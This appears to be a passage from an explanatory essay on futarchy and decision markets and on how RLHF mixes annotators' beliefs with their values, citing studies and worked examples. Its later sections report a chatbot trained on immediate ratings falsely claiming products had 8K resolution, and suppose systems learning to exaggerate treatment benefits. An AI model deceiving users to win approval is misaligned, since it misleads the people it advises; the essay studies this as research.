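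*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how people who propose a policy can raise its price without creating matching value. It concludes that organisations that judge proposals by the price of their own asset need someone to review proposals before traders see them. Those reviewers then have power that no market checks. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) adds that a few people may choose a market's design and the values built into it, even if members approve it in a routine vote. *Prediction Laundering* (2026), a study of the prediction market Polymarket, argues that treating prices as neutral hides how a platform's design and rules affect whose beliefs count.

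### What if no measure captures what people want?

Traders have no reason to care about anything the welfare measure leaves out. If the hall would replace a chapel that the town loves, and the measure doesn't include the chapel, losing the chapel won't affect the price. Hanson would start from something like national income and add happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), he also allows the measure to count actions that people consider good or bad in themselves, and he wants independent agencies to do the measuring.

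These additions help, but the representatives still have to decide how many points the chapel is worth. Some values can't be measured in points. Citizens may think the state must never punish an innocent person, but a 50-point penalty would still allow a policy that did so if traders expected it to gain 51 points elsewhere. The town would have to keep such policies out of the market.

Even with a good measure, futarchy can overrule everyone, as other forms of separate pooling can. In the secession example, two camps wanted independence for opposite reasons. A measure that gave the camps equal weight would keep the state in the union against every citizen's wishes.

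Companies have an easier task, because shareholders may agree to judge a decision by the share price. One of Hanson's standard examples is therefore a market on whether a company's shares would be worth more if it dismissed its chief executive.

### What have the trials found?

In the mid-2000s, Ford ran markets on whether particular car features would interest customers if the company tested them. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied these markets, and *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* quotes their results. High prices were roughly accurate, but low and intermediate ones were much too optimistic. Features that traded below their starting price never attracted enough interest. The essay suggests this was probably selection bias, since traders may have assumed that any feature Ford chose to test had some merit. But Ford told the researchers that it hadn't shown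 some of the features to customers and might have refunded those bets, so the results are weak evidence for the objection.

Manifold users also used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors. An opponent committed to a move before each round, and the users played whichever move had the highest price. The opponent could also bet, except in the last 12 hours. The market won the series 4–3, according to Manifold's newsletter, which expresses doubt that the result means much. Someone choosing moves at random would win such a series half the time.

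Most of the recent activity is in *decentralised autonomous organisations*, or DAOs, which manage shared funds through programs on a blockchain. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) explained futarchy to this audience, and MetaDAO, a platform for such markets, launched in November 2023. MetaDAO opens one market on the value of an organisation's token if a proposal passes and another on its value if the proposal fails. If the first price is higher, the proposal takes effect automatically. BTC-ECHO's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check* reports that organisations have used these markets to pay out their funds or destroy tokens against their founders' wishes. So the markets can overrule powerful insiders, but the article promotes MetaDAO's token as an investment and doesn't test whether the decisions were good.

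Hanson has a financial interest too. MetaDAO engaged him as an adviser under a proposal to pay him 0.1 percent of its token supply over two years, according to the project's own disclosures in Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing*.

In October 2026, *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, from the digital-asset investment firm Galaxy, estimated that decision markets controlled $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each. That figure measures how widely organisations use the markets, not the quality of the resulting decisions. A rise in a token's price after a decision doesn't show that the decision was good, because nobody can see what the price would have been otherwise. A DAO that followed Hanson's 5 percent rule could compare the proposals it rejected at random with those it adopted, but with so few rejections it would need hundreds of decisions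 to learn much.

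## Should an AI trained on human judgements separate beliefs from values?

Under futarchy, people express their values by voting and their beliefs by betting. AI developers more often collect a single judgement by asking people which of two answers they prefer. These judgements affect how a chatbot answers everyone who uses it, so the developers are aggregating opinions even if they don't intend to.

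### From comparisons to one score

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and people called *annotators* choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains another model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts the annotators' choices.
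3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that get high scores.

In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 0.6 for A predicts that people will choose A about 65 percent of the time. Training estimates the scores from people's choices. The developer usually fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, which Conitzer and colleagues consider an opaque or flawed way to aggregate preferences.

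An annotator mostly reports a belief when she compares two answers about the boiling point of water, and mostly expresses a taste when she compares a blunt reply with a gentle one. Judging advice about what to do involves both, because she has to predict what the advice will lead to and decide whether she wants that result.

### When annotators agree for opposite reasons

Suppose a village is considering a bypass. Half the villagers are shopkeepers, who want more visitors and are 90 percent sure that the bypass will bring them. The other half are residents who want fewer visitors and are 90 percent sure that the bypass will take them elsewhere. The effect a villager wants is worth +1, the opposite effect is worth −1, and the bypass costs each villager 0.2 either way. Without the bypass, everyone gets 0. By their own beliefs, every villager expects

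0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) − 0.2 = +0.6

A developer asks them to compare an answer that recommends the bypass with one that advises against it. They all prefer the first. If the noise in their choices follows the formula, they will pick it about 65 percent of the time, and the reward model will score it 0.6 higher than the other. RLHF therefore works like ex ante aggregation here. A machine built on Critch's theorem would also choose the bypass.

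| Credence that visitors will increase | Shopkeepers expect | Residents expect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own (0.9 and 0.1) | +0.6 | +0.6 | **+0.6** |
| Pooled (0.5) | −0.2 | −0.2 | **−0.2** |
| The shopkeepers' (0.9) | +0.6 | −1.0 | **−0.2** |

With linear pooling and equal weights, the pooled credence is 0.5 and both groups expect to lose. As in the secession example, the average is the same at any shared credence, so the developer doesn't need to know which group is right about the visitors. But it can't tell from the groups' comparisons that they want opposite things, which it needs to know.

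### Evidence that beliefs affect feedback

Annotators can be wrong even about what they see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an earlier experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it.

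Annotators' expectations matter too. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, one video showed faster driving with less room for error, and the other showed more cautious driving. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing.

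Of the 259 participants, the analysis used 46 from each group. Those who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The crash also led people to write more negative comments about the car's skills, which suggests it changed their beliefs about the car. But a vivid crash may also have made them care more about safety, so the study doesn't completely separate changes in beliefs from changes in values.

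Dandekar and colleagues also used simulated annotators to train an agent to cross a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, annotators who knew this produced a better average result than annotators who believed it never moved at random (−7.36 compared with −8.45). But when it moved at random a tenth of the time, the annotators with the false belief did better (3.11 compared with 1.47).

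### Why it is hard to separate them afterwards

Suppose a villager picks the answer that recommends the bypass. Her choice has several possible explanations:

- She wants more visitors and expects the bypass to bring them.
- She wants fewer visitors and expects the bypass to keep them away.
- She wants fewer visitors, expects the bypass to bring more, and always chooses what she thinks is worse.

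The last explanation is absurd, but her choices alone can't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and false beliefs. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is true even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help.

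Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because the simplest explanations include useless ones. In one, the villager is perfectly rational and wants only to do what she does. In another, she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. And for any sensible explanation, there is another about as simple in which she wants the opposite and always acts against her wishes.

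Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about people's values or rationality that observation alone can't justify. For example, we could ask the villager what she wants and assume that she usually means what she says. Because that assumption is reasonable, separating beliefs from values may still be possible, but the theorem shows that a developer can't do it simply by collecting more comparisons.

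In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show how suitable assumptions can help separate beliefs from values. A person watches short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. If we assumed her beliefs were correct, we would infer that she values the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by the rewards it contains plus her possibly mistaken estimate of what will follow.

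They prove that this method recovers what she wants if her goals fit a reward function and she judges every clip by one consistent set of beliefs about the future. But the clips have to show some of the things she cares about. Two pieces of advice about a bypass don't show the villagers any outcomes, so the developer would also have to ask them to compare a busier village with a quieter one.

Lang and Forré instead credit feedback to what the evaluator *believed* had happened. If she thought the robot had grasped the ball, her praise is evidence that she values grasping. Suppose she gives 5 points to a clip in which she believes the robot's hand moved smoothly and grasped the ball, and 1 point to a clip in which she believes it only moved smoothly. If each score is the sum of the values she places on the features, grasping is worth 4 points to her. But if she always believes that the two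 features occur together, the developer can't tell from her scores what each is worth. The method also requires the developer to know what she believes. Lang and Forré suggest estimating this with large AI models, but their work is theoretical.

Some annotators may not have a stable preference to separate into beliefs and values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or make up their minds on the spot. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The results therefore depend heavily on whose answers are counted, but this doesn't show that the remaining annotators were right. Annotators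 may also disagree because they understand a word like "helpful" differently, which a developer could mistake for a difference in values.

### Asking about outcomes and taking the facts from evidence

A developer could avoid much of this inference by asking people about outcomes and getting the facts elsewhere. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) similarly propose judging an AI's factual accuracy by calibration tests and forecasting scores instead of annotators' approval, while leaving room for different values where the trade-offs are legitimate. A business plan would then be judged by how well the business did rather than by whether an annotator liked the plan. They accept that somebody still has to choose which outcome matters, and would normally leave this to the user.

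In the bypass example, the AI would learn that shopkeepers want more visitors and residents want fewer, then use its own forecast for both groups. But, as with a decision market, nobody could fully check the forecast afterwards.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *RLHS*, where they trained chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator rates the advice immediately, so she has to predict how well it will turn out. In their method, *hindsight simulation*, an AI model simulates what the user would do and what would happen, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing the result.

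In the shopping test, a customer who bought something unsuitable scored −1, and one who bought nothing scored 0. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. During training with hindsight simulation, satisfaction and the score both rose, and the score ended above zero. A language model played the customers and evaluators during training, but a study with human participants also found that hindsight simulation improved both measures.

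The simulation could be wrong about what would happen. But if the simulator predicts how a product will perform without access to the chatbot's advice, the chatbot can't gain by making the product sound better than it is.

This method separates predicting an outcome from judging it, but Liang and colleagues didn't use it to combine the judgements of people who wanted different things. Suppose a developer did this for the bypass, using simulations in which visitors increased half the time. Shopkeepers would rate the bypass +0.8 when visitors increased and −1.2 when they didn't, while residents would rate it −1.2 and +0.8. The average would be −0.2, as in separate pooling. But the developer would have to record how strongly people felt. If each villager only said whether the bypass had been a good idea, every simulation would produce a tie, and the result wouldn't show the average loss of 0.2.

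### What would people want if they knew more?

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious idea, *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. In one of his examples, someone wants a diamond and would choose box A because she guesses the diamond is there. It is in box B, so in a sense she wants box B.

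Correcting false beliefs would deal with the bypass, because the groups agree only while their beliefs differ. But Yudkowsky's proposal also allows values to change. After more thought, shopkeepers might decide that a quiet village matters more than trade. The villagers would have no obvious way to check whether the AI had predicted this change correctly or had replaced their values with others.

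A developer could instead ask people what they would prefer if a particular belief of theirs were false. Kazeev and Phan consider this an improvement on ordinary feedback, but only a partial one, because people's existing beliefs may distort their answers.

### Principles from the public

In *constitutional AI*, a developer writes a list of principles, and an AI model uses them to revise and compare answers. If the public chose the principles, this would come fairly close to separate pooling, because people would supply the values and the model would supply the facts.

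In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans how an AI should behave. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic turned the popular statements into principles and trained a model on those principles. One principle favoured balanced and objective information, which leaves the model to decide what is accurate.

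But votes on principles can also depend on beliefs. One person may want an AI to refuse medical questions because she thinks its answers are usually wrong. Another may want this because he thinks only doctors should give medical advice. A count of votes doesn't distinguish between them, even though only she would have reason to change her vote if the answers became reliable.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's rankings of AI answers with rankings based on the *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts and explained their rankings. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the rules, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism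 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Someone who gives a low rank to an answer criticising a conspiracy theory may believe the theory or may find the answer rude. Participants' written explanations could help distinguish these reasons, but OpenAI describes using them to propose and check changes to its rules, not to separate factual disagreements from evaluative ones. Staff then reviewed the proposals and considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as mass manipulation. The company therefore relied largely on its own beliefs about the wider consequences, since the public had judged only individual answers. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

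| Design | Where do the values come from? | Where do the facts come from? | What happens to factual disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Annotators' choices | Mostly annotators' own beliefs | It disappears into the score |
| Judging outcomes | People's ratings of outcomes | Forecasts or simulations | One forecast replaces everyone's beliefs |
| Extrapolated volition | What people would want if they knew more | The AI's knowledge | The AI corrects people's beliefs before consulting their wishes |
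| Public principles | Votes or rankings | The model that applies the principles | It can still affect which principles people support |

Nobody appears to have published a test of full separate pooling, in which an AI combines many people's beliefs, combines their values separately and then uses both to choose its answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works on how AI systems can represent people who disagree. It sorts these systems' aims into showing a range of views, following a particular view and matching how common each view is in a population. A system could do all three without separating each person's beliefs from their values.

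### The case against correcting people's beliefs

Many questions don't divide cleanly into facts and values. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. More evidence won't settle which date to give, because the answer depends partly on whose history the question is about. An AI can give both dates, but it still has to decide which differences are worth mentioning. It also makes a value judgement when it decides how much evidence is enough to call a claim established.

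Chua and colleagues also asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. This is weaker evidence of shared but competing viewpoints than it seems, because participants accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers acceptable to a majority.

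A stronger objection is that an AI that supplies the facts gains power over the decision. Suppose everyone in the village wants more visitors and is 90 percent sure that the bypass will bring them. By their values, the bypass is worth building if the chance is above 60 percent. An AI that puts the chance at 65 percent will recommend building it, but an estimate of 55 percent will lead it to advise against building. A small error, or a small bias introduced by the developer, can therefore lead the AI to overrule a village that agrees about everything. And if many villages consult the same AI, they may all make the same mistake.

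An AI might also learn to mislead people for their own good. Kazeev and Phan point out that exaggerating a treatment's benefits can make patients more likely to stick to it, so a system rewarded only for good outcomes could learn to exaggerate. They would therefore forbid such lies, no matter how much good the lies did. Dandekar and colleagues raise a similar concern about showing annotators videos of what an AI can do. A representative sample of videos gives annotators more accurate beliefs, but a developer could hide the AI's failures to get the feedback it wants.

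People may also reject a decision based on beliefs they don't hold, as the argument from consent suggests. An adviser can avoid this by giving the shopkeepers and residents its 50 percent estimate and pointing out that the two groups expect opposite results. If the evidence persuades them, both groups will oppose the bypass because of their own values, so nobody will have to overrule them. They can still build it if the evidence doesn't persuade them.

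Most conversations with a chatbot don't require it to pool values. If a village shopkeeper asks whether a bypass would be good for her business, the AI can combine her aims with the best available evidence and tell her how uncertain the forecast is. It needs to weigh her aims against the residents' only when it acts for the whole village, or when its developer has to choose one default answer for everybody.
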